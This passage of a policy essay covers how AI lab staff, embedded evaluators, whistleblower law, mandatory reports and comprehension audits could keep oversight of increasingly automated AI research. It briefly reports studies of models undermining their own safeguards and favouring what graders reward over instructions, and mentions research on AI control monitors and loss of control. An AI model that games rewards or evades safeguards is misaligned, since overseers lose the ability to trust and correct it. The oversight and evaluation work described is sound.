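Someone can also stay mainly to notice and report wrongdoing or danger. Opponents of lab jobs doubt that a newcomer would be much use here. Labs reserve their most sensitive information for senior people, some of whom already say in private that they would speak up. A known whistleblower is unlikely to get access to sensitive research again. There may also be no single moment when the evidence is clear enough to convince outsiders, so a witness can easily wait too long.

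The earlier calculation about witnesses suggests that adding one can matter a great deal, but only when there are few. If each witness has a 2% chance of reporting some wrongdoing, as assumed there, one who joins 200 others raises the chance that anybody reports it by less than 0.04 percentage points. One who joins three others raises it by 1.9 points, more than fifty times as much. So a witness who keeps their access becomes more valuable as automation removes the others.

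Keeping that access is the difficult part, because a lab that cuts the number of people around its best models can choose whom to keep, and it may not choose those who ask awkward questions. The people most likely to remain are those the lab needs for reasons other than research, such as security engineers, lawyers and the staff who run the monitoring systems. Someone who wants to witness what the lab does may be better off in a dull job with broad access than in an exciting one on a single project.

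Witnesses also face risks unrelated to automation. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety staff suggests that people can lose their jobs over contact with outsiders that they believed was normal, so a careful employee gets written permission first. 80,000 Hours warns that people's views come to resemble those of their colleagues. Over time, a witness may stop being alarmed by things they would once have reported.

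### Working outside instead

In September 2026 two safety researchers explained publicly why they had left large labs for METR, a nonprofit evaluator. One of them, Benton, had led Anthropic's work on how people can supervise AI systems smarter than themselves. Benton writes in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) that competition pushes every lab to underinvest in safety. Many safety researchers feel trapped, because if their company stopped, less conscientious people would take its place.

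Benton thinks no single company can solve the problem, and he doesn't complain of being ignored at Anthropic. Labs could agree to restrain themselves together, but they would need political support and legal protection, since such an agreement might now break competition law. He doubts that politicians will be willing to act while a lab could lose control of its systems without the public ever knowing. So a job that makes the labs' work visible to outsiders comes first.

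The other researcher was Josh Engels, from Google DeepMind. Hindustan Times' *Google DeepMind researcher quits with grim warning on AI causing ‘immense harm’* (2026) reports that Engels thinks AI could cause immense harm within five years. Liu Xiaojie (2026), in *Warning of Runaway AI While Continuing to Train It*, a Chinese news report, adds that Engels turned down jobs at Anthropic and OpenAI and puts the chance of losing control of AI above 20%. At METR, Engels plans to study how training produces misaligned models, whether current remedies are good enough, and whether the industry is on course to solve the problem.

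Evaluators' influence comes from access to the models and from readers who trust their reports, not from a lab's dependence on their labour, so it needn't fall when agents take over the lab's research. One more evaluator can also make a large difference. According to Qureshi, METR has about 30 potentially valuable projects and enough staff for one or two a quarter. Finishing them at that pace would take roughly four to seven and a half years.

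Outside researchers can also sometimes get ahead of the labs. In *Reflections on AISI*, a former DeepMind researcher recalls that when the UK AI Security Institute began studying AI control, no developer had control safeguards in place, so the institute's researchers had to simulate defences and then attack them. OpenAI and Anthropic have since begun using monitors as safeguards, though the essay doesn't claim that the institute's work was the reason.

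But outsiders can't install a safeguard themselves, see only what a lab agrees to show them, and may have to accept redactions. Each departure also leaves one fewer critic inside. Benton and Engels are only two people, both with excellent prospects, and someone who regretted such a move would have less reason to write about it.

Both also brought to METR what they had learned at a lab. 80,000 Hours considers labs among the best places to gain skills and contacts for AI safety, so a few years inside can prepare someone for outside work. Anyone planning such a move should be careful about keeping lab stock, since evaluators and governments may worry about an employee with a financial stake in a lab.

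### Signs that should change a plan

The labs were still competing hard for senior researchers in mid-2026. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) reported in June that Noam Shazeer was leaving Google DeepMind for OpenAI and that John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for predicting protein structures, was going to Anthropic. Google had paid more than $2 billion to bring back Shazeer and part of his start-up's team. But bids for a few stars are weak evidence of other employees' leverage. How a lab responds when a good but little-known researcher resigns is better evidence.

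| Sign | What it probably means | What to consider |
|---|---|---|
| Managers stop trying to keep good researchers who aren't stars | Most staff have lost their leverage | Stop relying on a threat to leave |
| A small group gets the newest models, and safety staff aren't in it | Researchers and witnesses are losing sight of what matters | Seek a post in that group, or work outside |
| Staff approve agents' suggestions for months without changing any | The agents now make the small choices | Move to choosing problems, allocating compute or designing monitors |
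| Several well-argued objections in a row get no answer | Advice no longer reaches the people who decide | Change teams, or take the expertise elsewhere |
| Colleagues stop talking to outside experts | Speaking up has become riskier | Get permissions in writing and take legal advice |
| A condition for resigning comes true and the person stays | Pay or company loyalty may be affecting their judgment | Ask a friend outside the company to review the decision |

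A single sign of lost influence can mislead. A safety team may lose access to a model for a month because of a security scare, and an objection may go unanswered because it was wrong. But a person who writes down the signs in advance and checks them every six months is less likely to explain each one away.

Other evidence would favour a longer plan. If agents in late 2028 still couldn't manage projects that take an expert several months, it would be reasonable to estimate the yearly risk at nearer 10% than 40%, and training first would look better again. The same would be true if regulators began requiring qualified people to approve each new model.

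## Arrangements that could outlast staff influence

Staff who expect to lose their influence could use it now to win arrangements that would keep working after it is gone. For example, researchers a lab needs might press it to admit outside evaluators or to support a law requiring it to report on its automated research. How long such an arrangement lasts depends mainly on who can end it and what they would lose by doing so.

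### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

Embedded evaluators are outside assessors with access similar to an employee's, and they could take over some of the witnessing and expert advice that lab staff now provide. In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting a team of them. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes the pledge, under which the evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess training as well as finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks.

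Anthropic gave its reasons a month later in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The company wants to account publicly for its decisions, but publishing some of the evidence would help attackers or competitors. Evaluators can examine that evidence and publish their conclusions. Anthropic thinks evaluators should own no stock in the companies they assess.

Anthropic gave six METR employees equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) explains in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the company can require them to redact some sensitive findings but can't veto their reports. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that an earlier agreement let Anthropic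 block their review or remove any part of it. Anthropic removed nothing, but a veto can affect a review without being used, because evaluators who hope to be invited back may choose their words carefully.

Anthropic heavily redacted METR's November assessment of the company's pace, and METR found some of the redactions hard to describe without revealing what they hid. But METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It could also state its main conclusions about risk freely, and it told the public that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold. An employee who told a newspaper the same thing would have risked their job.

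Six evaluators could be as likely as a large staff to report wrongdoing, because reporting is their job. If each independently had a 50% chance of reporting some wrongdoing, the chance that at least one did would be about 98%, the same as for 200 employees with a 2% chance each. But the evaluators would have to see the wrongdoing first, and Lorica notes that METR's access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models was restricted.

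Gyges thinks METR can't be a meaningful check, because it has too few people, is too close to Anthropic, and has no authority that the company couldn't revoke. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to lab employees, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some lab employees. METR took no payment for the November assessment, according to Bot Mutiny, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

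Gyges is right that METR lacks the authority of a bank supervisor, who represents a regulator that can penalise the bank. METR can only publish or withdraw. Most employees have no formal authority either, so the more important difference between them and evaluators is that a lab loses only credibility when its evaluators leave. Evaluators therefore have leverage only while customers, lawmakers or investors care what they think.

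### OpenAI's narrower version

Sam Altman promised evaluators employee-like access in September too. OpenAI announced the first results on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Four organisations would each examine a different part of its work:

- Apollo Research is studying whether models try to undermine the safeguards on themselves or their successors, and whether anyone would notice.
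- METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for success at tasks.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, is reviewing the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behaviour.
- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, is helping to monitor and debug training.

Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks this resembles contract work and repeats a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

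The published terms differ a good deal:

| Evaluator | Size of the work | What it may publish | What the lab can keep out |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff, ongoing | Its findings, with no veto | Some sensitive information |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months | Two reports, and how the limits affected them | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable |
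| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | One report, and which requests for access OpenAI refused | Non-public information, and all results on models used only internally |

OpenAI can also delay bad news from outside assessors. The principles it published for them in September include time to fix problems before publication, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026).

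Transluce will see at least one internal model but can't tell the public what it finds. This restriction matters most here because staff are hardest to replace as witnesses before a model's release. However, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* promises an unredacted report to the board's Safety and Security Committee, and Transluce can also take disputes to that committee. This gives the board a source of information besides management.

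Worried staff also can't easily take their concerns to the evaluators. If an employee contacts Apollo without OpenAI's pre-approval, Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though Apollo can say when OpenAI refuses to confirm something. None of the four evaluators has access to OpenAI's internal Slack, according to Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale.

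Tomek Korbak, one of the three safety employees OpenAI dismissed, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to retreat from quietly. OpenAI told NPR that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors, and that they can ask to speak to more employees. Transluce says it doesn't have employee-like access, but it and OpenAI have agreed to aim for a broader assessment in early 2027. Mowshowitz also credits OpenAI with choosing credible partners when nobody had forced it to.

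OpenAI's limits on Apollo's access may already be affecting the work. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a conclusion on its main questions. Apollo can at least explain this in public because it negotiated what it calls "meta-transparency" rights, which *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats as an essential part of the deal.

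Even with better access, an evaluator could confirm that a lab had followed its policy without knowing whether the policy made its models safe. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that labs don't make standardised safety claims that anyone could cleanly verify, and that there is no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. Experienced staff now help judge whether a lab's policy makes its models safe, so evaluators would need similar judgment to replace them.

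### Legal protection for whistleblowers

A lab can't repeal legal protections for its staff the way it can end an evaluator's access. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, bars developers of the most powerful models from punishing certain employees for reporting a breach of the Act or a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. A catastrophe here means a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

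This protection covers only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents, so a pretraining researcher such as Jacob Coxon might not qualify. They can report to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities, or to people inside the company with power over the problem. It doesn't cover reports to journalists or outside evaluators. California's general labour law protects any employee who reports lawbreaking to the authorities, but much of what worries safety staff is legal.

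A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would go further. Senator Chuck Grassley and several colleagues from both parties introduced it in May 2025. It would cover contractors as well as employees, and would protect reports of a serious danger even if the company had broken no law. Congress didn't pass it that year, and it will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027 unless it passes before then.

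Whistleblower protection makes each witness more likely to speak, but it helps less when there are fewer witnesses. Suppose a law doubled the chance that each witness reports some wrongdoing, from 2% to 4%. With ten witnesses, the chance of at least one report would rise from 18% to 34%. With three, it would rise only from 6% to 12%, and each would need to be about 21% likely to report for that chance to reach 50%. If agents did all the work with no human witnesses, the law would have no one to protect. Embedded evaluators could serve as witnesses, but SB 53 doesn't cover them, because they work for other organisations and it protects only a developer's own employees.

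### Mandatory reports on automated research

Governments could also require labs to disclose some of what staff now notice. In their paper on an intelligence explosion, Chan and colleagues want policymakers to consider standardised reports to governments and third-party auditors. The reports would help show whether AI progress is likely to accelerate sharply, whether it has begun to, and how well people still oversee the work.

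Reports on oversight would do the most to replace staff influence. Labs would have to disclose how they decide to expand an AI research system's internal use, which high-stakes research decisions such systems take part in, how people oversee them, and what has gone wrong. For instance, if a lab reported that models had chosen most of its recent training changes, an official could ask who had checked those choices, even if nobody at the lab had complained.

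Chan and colleagues think existing rules either don't adequately cover a lab's internal use of AI for research or don't specify which measures to report. These rules include SB 53, the European Union's code of practice and a New York law. OpenAI and Anthropic publish some figures voluntarily, but the coverage is uneven and either company could stop.

A mandatory report can still be wrong. Today, a researcher who knows a figure is misleading can object before the report goes out. Once those researchers are gone, someone else has to check the figures. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could require accredited auditors to test AI systems before a lab uses them internally, or could place auditors inside some labs, much as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps inspectors at power plants. That would give evaluators the authority that Gyges says METR lacks.

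Legal powers can also be misused. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed system could let a government slow every company except one it favours. The US government's treatment of Anthropic in 2026, after the company refused the Pentagon's terms, makes this a realistic concern. A federal law could also override state laws, and some of the industry's political allies want one that does.

### Comprehension audits

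Reports and evaluators mostly carry information out of a lab. Comprehension audits would also make the lab keep people who understand its work. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, propose that independent auditors should question the people responsible for a piece of research. An audit would go as follows:

1. The auditors choose a piece of work for which somebody is accountable, such as a completed experiment, a new dataset or a change to the training method. They pick some at random and others because people seem to have reviewed them too little.
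2. They study the design, code and results without warning the team.
3. They summon the people who directed the work and accepted its results, however much of it agents did. The notice is short, so that nobody has time to cram. If the meeting doesn't happen in time, the work goes on hold.
4. For up to about 90 minutes, the team explains how the work functions, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They may use AI to find files but not to answer questions. For every important aspect, at least one person must be able to answer.
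5. The auditors give a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. They expect thorough knowledge of the design, the code's behaviour and the research process, and good familiarity with the results. The team doesn't have to explain what happens inside a neural network, since the whole field understands that poorly.
6. After a failure, the lab must pause the release of every system that depends on the work, even for internal use, until the team has repaired the gap in its understanding. An executive is responsible for the repair. A unit that fails repeatedly loses its permission to release anything and has to withdraw affected releases.

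The team can appeal to a review board, but the pause continues during the appeal. Failing an audit would not count against anyone in a performance review, because people who fear punishment would have more reason to bluff.

A lab wouldn't need to audit everything. If a quarter of its work would fail an audit, 17 random audits would have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure (1 − 0.75<sup>17</sup>). If only 5% would fail, a 99% chance would take 90 audits, so auditors would need clues about where to look.

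Comprehension audits could also restore staff leverage, although Bodkin and colleagues don't present this as their purpose. Under their proposal, when an expert on an important system leaves, the remaining staff would have about two months to show that they understand it, or they would have to stop building on it. In the earlier example, a lab whose agents both direct and execute research loses only 5% of its output if all 100 researchers leave. If that lab also had to pass these audits, a full walkout could soon stop work on its most important systems.

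A lab might resist them for the same reason. Bodkin and colleagues cite Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent. He thinks Anthropic is moving towards a stage of automation where Claude starts most agents and people step in only for exceptions. At that stage, perhaps nobody would have directed a given piece of work closely enough to pass the audit. The lab would then have to slow down until somebody understood the work, or get the audit weakened.

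Public software projects provide evidence that people are paying less attention. Bodkin and colleagues studied code changes from 224 organisations between early 2024 and mid-2026. By the end, the median regular contributor produced nearly three times as much code, while reviewers' comments per line fell to 46% of the earlier rate, and to 36% where the contributor had visibly used AI. Reviewers therefore probably wrote about as many comments as before, but spread them over far more code. Fewer comments per line don't necessarily mean that reviewers understand the code less, and open projects may differ from labs.

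No lab has tried a comprehension audit. The pilot that Bodkin and colleagues propose wouldn't require the lab to stop anything, and they acknowledge that evaluators who depend on a lab's cooperation may hesitate to fail that lab.

### Principles trained into the models

Agents doing the research would follow the principles they learn in training, so a safety researcher who adds one good sentence to those principles might influence every agent in the company for years.

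In *Claude's constitution*, the January 2026 document describing the character it wants its models to have, Anthropic notes that people who seize power illegitimately have usually needed many others to cooperate. It worries that replacing those others with AI would remove a check, and it wants Claude to refuse to help with illegitimate seizures of power, even if Anthropic asks. A model that refused would be doing what the researchers in Forethought's scenario of a government AI project failed to do.

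But in the same document, Anthropic asks Claude not to resist correction. Claude may decline to take part in something, but it shouldn't sabotage the work or try to escape retraining. Anthropic has a good reason for this, because nobody can yet verify that a model's values are sound, and a model with bad values that resisted correction would be dangerous. So the company can retrain a model that refuses, and a principle restrains the company's leaders only as long as they leave it in place.

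A company can easily change such a text, as OpenAI did with its Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company makes faithfulness the foundation, within boundaries that OpenAI itself sets, and drops much of its detailed guidance on style. It argues that more capable models need judgment in situations their instructions don't cover.

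Inside a lab, an agent mostly serves the intent of the lab's managers. A faithful agent would therefore extend their influence, unless its other values led it to object. Which value takes priority in a hard case depends on how the principles are worded and how the model is trained, and OpenAI controls both. Outsiders can compare published versions of the principles, but a lab could train an internal model on different principles without telling them.

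Models also don't reliably follow what their developers write. Apollo Research and OpenAI found that, during reinforcement learning, models can increasingly favour what they expect a grader to reward over a user's instructions or the stated preferences of OpenAI's leaders. A principle that staff had won could therefore stay in the written rules but gradually lose its effect. Noticing this would require testing models during training, which Apollo and METR are now meant to do at OpenAI.

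### Promises that labs later weakened

Labs have often weakened voluntary commitments when keeping them became expensive. Google did this with its promise about weapons, and OpenAI did it with its promise of compute for its safety team. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its safety requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Altman promised employee-like access, which led nine weeks later to a much narrower pilot.

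Anthropic's case is the most important because the company had made the strongest promise. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, committed the company to pause training or delay a release whenever it couldn't meet its own safety requirements for the next level of capability. The February 2026 version reportedly removed this hard commitment to pause.

Anthropic had several reasons. If it stopped while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the most capable models. Tests were also less decisive than the company had hoped, so it often could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. And some of the strongest safeguards might be impossible for any company to achieve without help from governments, which had been slow to act.

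These reasons are plausible, and many safety researchers give the first one themselves. But competition was already intense in 2023, and the pause would only have mattered when it put the company at a disadvantage. Employees who joined Anthropic because of the promise could not stop the company from dropping it, because the board approves new versions of the policy. In return, Anthropic now publishes regular Risk Reports, which make it easier for outsiders to argue that it should stop. METR's public disagreement with the company in November was about one of these reports.

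The competition argument would have less force against a rule that bound every lab. An audit law that applied to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google wouldn't put the most careful of them at a disadvantage, at least within one country. Repealing it would also take a public vote, whereas a company can change its policy in a board meeting. But laws take years to pass, and labs may stop needing researchers before then.

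In the meantime, staff could ask for voluntary arrangements that are awkward to abandon. For example, a lab could sign a two-year agreement with an evaluator, let the evaluator announce any cut to its access the same day, and commit to giving a month's public notice before changing the principles it trains into its models. The lab could still back out of all three, but people outside would find out in time to object.
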